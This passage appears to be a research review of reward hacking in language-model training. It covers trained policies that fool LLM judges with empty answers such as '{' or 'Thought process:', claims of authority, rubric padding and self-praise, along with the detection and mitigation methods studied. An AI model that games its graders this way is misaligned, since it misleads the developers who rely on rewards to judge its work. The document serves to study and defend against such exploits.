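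The researchers trained Llama 2 with PPO, using a larger language model to play the customer and the evaluator, and measured satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. With immediate ratings, average satisfaction reached 0.97 while true utility was −0.71. Utility can't fall below −1 and is negative only for unsuitable purchases, so at least 71 per cent of the customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. With hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. When the small chatbot model simulated the results itself, less accurately, true utility was still 0.12.

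The study then tested two chatbots based on Llama 3 with real people, randomly assigning 200 participants to one or the other across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end of the conversation and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
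| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked only for ratings at the end of the conversation would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots. People's early ratings of the first chatbot also did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen.

There is good evidence that the improvement carries over to people, at least for simple purchases. The training feedback came from a language model, so the researchers also checked whether people would agree with it. In all ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the model chose the same store as the majority, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

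The paper also proves a limit on the error that comes from stopping the simulation too early. Suppose each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at any step varies by at most D. If the evaluator sees N steps, the difference in value between two policies is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, the limit is 9 for an evaluator who sees no later steps, 1.09 for one who sees 20 and 0.05 for one who sees 50. The limit covers only the part of the future that the simulation leaves out, so it doesn't protect against errors in the part the simulation shows.

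The evaluator can also see the result of a purchase and still not know about better options. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both option A, at $950, and option B, at $770, had them. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only A did, so she paid $180 too much. Her dishwasher had adjustable racks, so the result gave her no reason to mark the chatbot down. The researchers tested a version that reveals everything about all the options, but real customers rarely learn that much about products they didn't buy.

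### When outcomes become part of the reward

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly object to hindsight feedback because it makes approval depend on outcomes. In their loan experiment, this dependence was enough for the agent to relearn its trick. For future systems much more capable than people, they think it is safer for overseers to judge a step by whether it seems wise, and to fix single-step tricks, such as flattery, by other means.

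The objection is weaker for the shopping chatbot, because nothing it tells the customer can change whether a television is 8K, whereas the loan agent's summary could sway the decision. The risk depends on how much an agent controls the results used to judge it. An agent that runs a business for a year can influence its sales figures in many ways the owner wouldn't approve of.

Foresight has the opposite weakness. An overseer who approves advice because it seems wise may be relying on what the adviser told her, which is how the shopping chatbot earned its high ratings. Perhaps developers should use hindsight where results are hard to manipulate and foresight elsewhere, but neither paper tests this combination.

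### Help for the person judging

An AI assistant could point out errors or find the relevant passage before an evaluator's time runs out. Wen and colleagues list proposals of this kind, including written critiques, debates between models and automatic test cases, but note that researchers had rarely tried them on subtle, misleading errors. More recent studies of AI assistance give mixed results.

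The most encouraging result comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), in which people checked whether the paperwork in debt cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded to the claim. An assistant that cited the documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and shortened the review by 24 to 34 per cent. It reduced errors about the debtor's address by 48 per cent. This kind of help suits the address requirement because reviewers can follow the citation and check the address themselves.

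An assistant helps less when the person has to judge its opinion. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. They also changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17 per cent) as when it was wrong (21 per cent). The researchers conclude that experts often recognise a bad assessment without revising their rating. An AI trained on such ratings could therefore go unpenalised for errors that the experts had noticed.

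In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), AI assistance raised or lowered people's accuracy by only a few percentage points. Groups of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and the AI 65.3 per cent, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right about 78 or 79 per cent of the time. Rules for choosing between their answers were only slightly more accurate than the better of the two, because it is hard to tell when each is wrong.

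*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) explains why a weak assistant might still be useful. The study gave people an AI fact-checker to help them judge statements that the AI was less confident about, and on which it was less accurate than they were. The AI's verdicts might mislead people, or people might learn to ignore it. But it also supplied search results and verified quotations, which could help them reach the right verdict even when the AI's was wrong.

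A tool that marked which quotations really appeared in the passage would have helped hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' study. It would have exposed the invented figures about open-access journals in seconds. It wouldn't have flagged real sentences taken out of context, and a model trained against readers who had the tool would probably learn to use more of those.

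## Empty answers that a language-model judge marks correct

Some large language models accept a lone punctuation mark as the answer to a maths problem, even when they have the correct answer to compare it with. Policies trained on such verdicts have learned to write little else. Comparing two short pieces of text is easier than the task in Wen and colleagues' study, where hurried readers had to check answers against a long story.

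### Comparing an answer with the key

When a problem has a known answer, a *rule-based verifier*, an ordinary program with hand-written rules, can decide whether the policy's answer equals the reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular verifiers on maths problems. The answers these verifiers accepted were almost always correct, but they rejected about 14 per cent of the correct answers. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference answer gave the same angle as π/4. On a broader set of questions that included physics and finance, the three verifiers accepted only 35 to 58 per cent of the correct answers.

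An LLM judge can often tell that two differently written answers mean the same thing. Given a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, it outputs YES or NO, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. The prompt in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tells the judge to compare only the final answers, and to output NO if the solution is unclear or incomplete. A response containing only the words "Thought process:" should therefore fail every time.

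Huang and colleagues give an example in which the problem was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy's whole answer was "{". The judge marked it correct. Its written reasoning added the missing number, giving the policy's answer as "{0.3}", and then treated a set containing only 0.3 as equivalent to 0.3.

The judge had all the information it needed, but it didn't reliably check whether the policy had given an answer. In the robot hand case, by contrast, the picture didn't show how far the hand was from the ball.

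### The model that stopped solving problems

Zhao and colleagues came across the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A model from the same family, about ten times as large, judged its responses. Qwen2.5-7B's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Afterwards the researchers gave it 5,000 new questions, and 94 per cent of its responses were just "Thought Process:". Nearly all the others were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90 per cent of these responses correct.

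The policy probably learned this trick easily because many genuine solutions start with a phrase like this, so it only had to stop writing early.

The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. They used about 18,000 questions from five collections. None of these responses answers any question, so the share that a judge accepts is its false positive rate.

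| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The averages hide large differences between subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet marked a blank space correct on 57.7 per cent of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, but never did so on a collection of factual and commonsense questions.

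Among the Qwen models, the largest marked empty answers correct much more often than the one with 7 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large model tends to solve the problem itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's, so it outputs YES when those two match. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt, which left the judge nothing to solve. The average share of empty answers that the largest Qwen model marked correct fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on primary-school maths and from 51.4 to 4.9 per cent on the factual and commonsense questions. But on NaturalReasoning, a collection of reasoning questions on many topics, it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent, so their explanation can't account for most of the errors there.

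Asking the judge to reason before each verdict, and taking the majority of five verdicts, had mixed results. On the factual and commonsense questions, it cut the rate at which the largest Qwen model marked empty answers correct from 51.4 to 5.3 per cent, but on primary-school maths it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent.

### Twenty thousand first sentences

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues trained it on examples of the mistake:

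1. They started with 160,000 responses that a large model had already marked as correct or incorrect.
2. They had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode".
3. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO.
4. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set to predict the labels.

The new judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1 per cent of the time on average, and at most 2.9 per cent for any one response on any collection. None of the ten had appeared in its training data. It also agreed with human graders on real answers about as well as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't simply learned to reject more answers.

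Most of this improvement came from training on the 160,000 responses. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on those responses alone, averaged 1.1 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for the untrained model. The added sentences helped most in the worst cases, reducing the highest rate from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent.

These tests used a fixed list of responses, though, and a policy in training can go beyond it.

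### The more accurate verifier was the one that failed

Training a judge can also make it easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, using rules to check its answers and an LLM judge to recheck only the ones the rules rejected. The judge was first a small general-purpose model, and then a version of that model they had trained to verify answers.

In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. Both cover only answers that the rules had rejected.

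| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Policy's best average score on six maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | | | 55.0 |
| Rules and the general-purpose judge | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| Rules and the specially trained judge | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |

The specially trained judge was better on both measures, yet the policy learned less from it. Huang and colleagues found out why by having GPT-4o grade samples of the policy's answers. GPT-4o's grades stayed close to the training rewards until about iteration 450, when the rewards surged and the grades fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with single symbols such as "{" or long strings of random characters.

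The same thing happened on a second maths collection and on the broader science questions. After training on the science questions with this judge, the policy scored 35.9 per cent on a difficult science test, slightly below its score of 36.4 per cent before training.

The judge had learned from a strong model's attempts at real problems, and the researchers measured its accuracy on similar attempts. Such attempts would rarely, if ever, include a lone bracket, so the measured accuracy didn't cover the outputs the policy later found.

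Huang and colleagues had more success with xVerify, a judge that outputs a verdict without written reasoning. In a separate test with 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answers, the larger version of xVerify accepted 0.4 per cent on average, while the specially trained judge accepted 18.8 per cent. When xVerify replaced that judge in training, its rewards never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers think an answer can mislead a judge more easily when the judge writes out its reasoning, as happened with "{". That is plausible, but xVerify was also trained differently, and they used it in only one training run.

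The policy never exploited the general-purpose judge, which is puzzling because that judge also did badly in the separate test. It accepted 23.6 per cent of the lone symbols, against 29.5 per cent for the specially trained judge, and it accepted random characters about twice as often. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the judge's flaws.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict which flaw a policy will exploit. Their starting point is that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get the pattern's *exposure*:

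exposure = N × p̂ × FPR.

N is the number of responses in each training step. The *propensity* p̂ is the share of the policy's responses that follow the pattern before training starts, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate on that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

The runs used 32 problems per step and 8 responses per problem, so N was 256. In one run, two patterns competed. One was a claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct"), and the other was a claim to have a proof, with no proof given.

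| | Claim of authority | Claim of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's responses | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Responses per step, out of 256 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 61% | 90% |
| **Exposure** | **3.3** | **1.4** |

The claim of a proof fooled the judge more easily than the claim of authority, but the policy made it much less often. Exposure correctly predicted that the policy would exploit the claim of authority first. In the main runs, the lowest exposure of any pattern the policy exploited was 1.92. The claim of authority had an exposure well above that, and the claim of a proof had one below it.

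The level of 1.92 may depend on the length of the run. In the main runs, the first pattern to take hold had earned between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand, and the number of steps this took was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. A pattern with half the exposure needs about twice as many steps, so patterns below 1.92 might also take hold in runs longer than Lyu and colleagues' 300 steps.

The false positive rate has to be measured with the exact string and prompt that training will use. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 24 per cent of the problems in MATH, and on 12 per cent when they removed the question from the prompt. Lyu and colleagues also left out the question, but they used a different prompt and different maths problems, and the same model accepted the string 86 per cent of the time. Leaving out the question is evidently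 not a dependable fix.

Newer judges aren't always safer. Lyu and colleagues checked two models from 2026. One accepted "{" on 84.7 per cent of problems, while the other accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 per cent and almost no other empty answers.

### Thirty-six training runs

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that rarely produces empty answers on its own. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught it 14 patterns of empty answers, 13 from Huang and colleagues' test and one from Zhao and colleagues. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct solutions, replaced about a quarter of them with these patterns, and trained the model on the resulting set.

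Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples. The researchers made three versions of the policy and rotated these percentages, so that every pattern was rare in one version and common in another. This let them change how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

They then ran the main experiment with seven judges:

- 24 runs paired four judges with hard and easy problems, using each version of the policy once.
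- 9 runs tested three further judges on hard problems only.
- 3 runs used a policy without planted patterns, also on hard problems.

The original model had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. A rule-based check identified the wrong answers, but the policy never received its results. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test responses that followed it and that the judge wrongly marked correct had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests.

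The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 of them, it had the highest value on neither rate.

The false positive rate alone separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones nearly as well as exposure does. For a randomly chosen pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97 per cent of the time, and the false positive rate does so 94 per cent of the time. Exposure has the clearest advantage in choosing between several patterns that all fool the judge.

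To test this choice directly, Lyu and colleagues set up six more runs, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the two separate rates gave different predictions, and recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

Exposure may also explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both of the judges from that study. On hard problems, the policies exploited the specially trained judge in all three runs. They exploited the general-purpose judge in one run, the only run against that judge in which any pattern's exposure was above 1.92. The averages from the earlier test hid a large difference between the judges. The specially trained judge accepted "{" on 63 per cent of problems and the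 general-purpose one on 13 per cent.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems. The judges accepted the planted patterns equally often on easy and hard problems, but the agents never adopted the patterns on easy problems, even at exposures of up to 9.4.

Part of the reason lies in the training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, it originated in DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy writes a group of responses to the same problem, and training compares each one with the rest of its group. A response with reward r gets the *advantage*

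A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight. The mean reward is then q, and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted response has a reward of 1, so its advantage is

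(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted responses | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| q | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Advantage if accepted | √(7 × 0.875 / 1) = 2.47 | √(7 × 0.25 / 6) = 0.54 |
| Advantage if rejected | −0.35 | −1.62 |

On the hard problem, an accepted exploit may be the only success in its group, and training reinforces it more than four times as strongly as on the easy one. In the actual runs, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. Training therefore reinforced an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

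Judges don't accept an exploit every time, so the last row of the table also matters. If a judge accepts a pattern 61 per cent of the time, the values in the table give the pattern an average advantage of about 0.61 × 2.47 − 0.39 × 0.35 = 1.37 on the hard problem. On the easy one, the average is about 0.61 × 0.54 − 0.39 × 1.62 = −0.30, so training makes the pattern rarer. An exploit spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the competing responses, and on easy problems most of those are correct solutions.

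A version of exposure that accounts for this competition separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than plain exposure, scoring 99 per cent instead of 97.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. But Lyu and colleagues calculate that with this variant, an accepted exploit would still be worth about twice as much on hard problems, because it still subtracts the group's mean.

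Their hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of two collections, so difficulty wasn't the only difference between them.

### Blocking one exploit

A developer who discovers that a policy is answering "{" might add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked. In two of them they blocked the pattern that had won before, and the policy exploited another one only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 in the other. In the other two they blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, and the winner stayed the same. Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four repeated runs.

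Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In one run, the policy started to exploit "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced "{". The judge accepted "{" 69 per cent of the time and "Thought process:" 86 per cent. Once "{" filled most groups, it was compared mainly with other copies of itself, and only a pattern that the judge accepted even more often could start to replace it. The exposure of "Thought process:" before training was only 1.46, so a pattern with exposure below 1.92 can still become a problem after the policy has learned to exploit another.

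A broader check may work better than banning one string. In *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which overwhelmed the LLM judge into accepting them. The researchers added a general check of the answer's style and reported no further exploitation.

### Policies without planted patterns

The main limitation of Lyu and colleagues' experiment is that they planted the patterns. Before planting, only 19 of the small model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which of the available exploits a policy will learn first, but it can't show how often exploits emerge without planting.

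The policies in Zhao and colleagues' and Huang and colleagues' experiments did find exploits without any being planted. Those policies were larger, and Huang and colleagues' runs also generated far more responses. With 8 responses to each of 1,024 problems per iteration, they had generated about 3.7 million by iteration 450, compared with 76,800 in a complete run by Lyu and colleagues. Exposure rises in proportion to the number of responses per step, so 300 steps without an exploit in a small run are weak evidence that a large run would avoid one.

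*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes another unplanned case. When a policy trained against a judge that gave only pass or fail, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into blank outputs.

Some other judges don't cause this problem. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares several flawed verifiers with an exact one and classes an LLM judge among the harmless ones, because its errors didn't change how the responses ranked. The policy did exploit two other verifiers that were too lenient.

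*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) recommends that developers check whether the wrong answers a verifier accepts are ones the model already produces. This is close to measuring exposure, and it requires little sampling. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sampled responses to estimate the propensities for each version of the policy and level of difficulty, about 5 per cent of what one training run generates.

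Such a check covers only the patterns someone thought to look for. Huang and colleagues added lone symbols and random characters to their list after a policy had used them to fool a judge.

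## Responses that satisfy a rubric without being better

Advice about a child's injury has no single correct wording, so a judge can't compare it with an answer key as it could a maths answer. To train models on such questions, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of things a good response should contain. The policy earns reward for each item that an LLM judge ticks.

### Four criteria about an elbow

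Every prompt has its own rubric. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, and the judge gives it a verdict g_k, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response collects:

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k.

Some rubrics also list undesirable properties, and a response earns the weight of those by avoiding them.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, an injury in which a ligament at the elbow slips out of place. The table below lists four of its 16 criteria in simplified form, with invented weights. Suppose the policy answers: "Nursemaid's elbow mostly affects toddlers and preschoolers. It becomes rarer as children grow, because their ligaments get stronger."

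| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Says it is much less common after 5 and very rare after 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains that the bone widens and the ligament strengthens | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Says that cases peak between ages 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **0** | **0.8** |

The user asked for an age range and the response gave no ages, yet the lenient judge awards it 80 per cent of the credit. A guess of "between 6 and 9" would probably lose the four points for the age range with either judge. A policy that can't produce the correct ages therefore scores higher by giving a vague answer.

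### A cheap judge and an expensive one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's progress consists of such credit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, using GRPO, which rewards a response for scoring higher than other responses to the same prompt. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

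As the reference check, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's responses with the same rubrics. The panel's verdicts were never part of the reward.

On responses from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of the medical criteria and 76 per cent of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects. Of all the criteria it checked, the weak judge wrongly accepted 10 per cent in medicine and 20 per cent in science, while the strong judge wrongly accepted about 5 per cent.

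An error in every ten verdicts may sound tolerable, but training looks for those errors. To track this, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts every 25 training steps and calculated an *exploitation rate*:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it 25 steps earlier. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel models reject four of them, the rate is 40 per cent.

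| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected most of the policy's apparent new gains. In medicine, the panel's reward for this policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

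However, the exploitation rate could rise without any new exploits. Responses vary between tests, so some criteria flip from rejected to accepted by chance. Once real improvement stops, these flips make up a larger share of the newly accepted criteria. They are most likely in borderline cases, where a weak judge is often wrong.

HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides better evidence that the policy got worse. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. That is still above its starting score, so the policy had learned something useful before it got worse. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

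### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel disagreed. They had GPT-5.4 explain each mistake in one sentence, then grouped the explanations into three types.

One of their sample criteria requires a response to say that plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The responses in the table are invented, and each fails that criterion in a different way.

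| Mistake | Share of cases | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion as the whole | 36.0% | "Plasma increases more than red cell mass." |
| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | "The blood becomes more dilute." |
| Matching the topic or a related idea instead of the claim | 29.4% | "Pregnancy changes the blood in important ways." |

The middle row doesn't explain why blood becomes dilute. The judge fills in the explanation from its own knowledge, much as the maths judge filled in the missing number when the policy answered "{".

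The judges were told to mark a criterion as met only if the response satisfied every part of it. Their most common mistake, at 32.9 per cent of all cases, was still to pass a response that satisfied only one of two required parts.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in rubric checking in general rather than in one model's blind spots. They may be right, but their method could have made the proportions look more alike than they were. GPT-5.4 had to describe every mistake without mentioning its subject matter, and a smaller model then sorted the descriptions into a few categories.

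### How far to trust the panel

All these figures depend on the panel's unanimous rejections being correct. To check this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on 200 prompts, with roughly 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies fails. A score of 100 means perfect agreement.

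| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel, when it rejects unanimously | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel and the strong training judge both agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other on similar tasks. Their agreement with experts therefore gives little reason to side with the panel when the judge accepts a criterion and the panel rejects it, so some of the 15 to 28 per cent "exploitation" under the strong judge may be the panel's mistakes.

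The panel members agreed with one another on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria. This agreement rate isn't directly comparable with macro-F1, but all three models may still make some of the same errors, which a unanimous vote can't remove.

The experts also graded responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which was trained against these judges. Huang and colleagues' maths judge also looked accurate on ordinary answers, until a policy learned to exploit it with a lone bracket. Expert grades of the trained policy's final responses would test the panel much better, but the study does not include any. The panel is a less likely explanation for the rise under the weak judge, because HealthBench showed a decline with a different grader and different rubrics.

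### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect judge can still reward a bad response. In the elbow example, a response could meet all four criteria and add that the injury is contagious. None of the criteria mentions contagion, so it would earn a reward of 1.

To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from before and after training with the strong judge on medical prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

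| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The original model also won the comparisons made without the rubric in the other three runs. The weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the strong judge.

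One possible reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9 per cent to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but they cannot list every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

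The full elbow rubric illustrates what pushes a policy toward such responses. A single sentence could answer the question, and the rubric requires brevity, but it also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical names for the injury, each used at least twice.

The instructions for the comparison without a rubric favored short responses, though. They told the panel to count false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. Factual correctness depended on the number of errors, so a response three times as long would tend to lose points even if it was no less reliable per sentence. Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis fits this reading. As responses to a prompt met more of the "contain" criteria, they made more false claims, but the proportion of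 claims that were false didn't change.

The size of the panel's preference for the original model depends partly on those instructions, although padding is a real fault and five errors in a long answer may well be worse for a patient than two in a short one. On HealthBench, where avoiding faults carries 22.5 per cent of the rubric weight, the loss in overall quality was only 0.24 points. No doctors compared the two models' answers, so we don't know how many would also prefer the original.

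### Planting a weakness in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one known bias at a time. One judge scored each response by its rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if it detected a chosen feature. The researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy started to optimize for the bonus.

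Qwen3-4B was trained on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, with four biases for each. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the training step at which the exploitation began.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings | not exploited | 68 |
| A particular format | 301 | not exploited |
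| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |

How soon the policy exploited a feature depended on whether good responses already contained it. In the first 60 steps, the odds that a response praised itself were about half as high for good responses as for the rest, so rewarding quality discouraged self-praise. The favoured words were about as common in good responses as in bad ones, and the policy exploited them much sooner. This pattern held within each dataset, though each had only three exploited runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced the feature in the two runs without exploitation.

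Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The format was the exception, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the policy produced the format 66 per cent of the time and the others at least 95 per cent of the time.

Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge favored particular words, the score rose only to 44.4. With a bias toward blessings it rose to 43.2, and with a bias toward self-praise it fell to 36.1. In the first two cases the policy improved slightly while exploiting the judge, so a developer who only compared scores before and after training would not have noticed the problem.

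Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It could read the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version found all six cases, and its estimates of the starting step were off from the reference by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six, because a blessing at the end of one answer looks harmless until someone notices that every answer now has one. Each of the six runs had a single strong bias, but a real judge's biases are probably weaker and mixed together.

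### A signal for when to stop

If a policy improves before it deteriorates, a developer can't tell from the training judge's reward when to stop training. Having three frontier models grade every test could help identify the policy's peak, but it is expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each test prompt.
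2. Calculate how likely the policy is to write each of those responses with the rubric in view, and how likely without it.
3. Subtract the logarithm of the first probability from the logarithm of the second, and average the result per token.

If a token has a probability of 50 per cent with the rubric and 40 per cent without it, it contributes ln 0.4 − ln 0.5 = −0.22 to the gap. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 45 per cent, the contribution shrinks to −0.11. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much as it would if it could read the rubric.

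In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. In tests with three sizes of policy and the weak judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 per cent of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent when stopping at the weak judge's highest reward.

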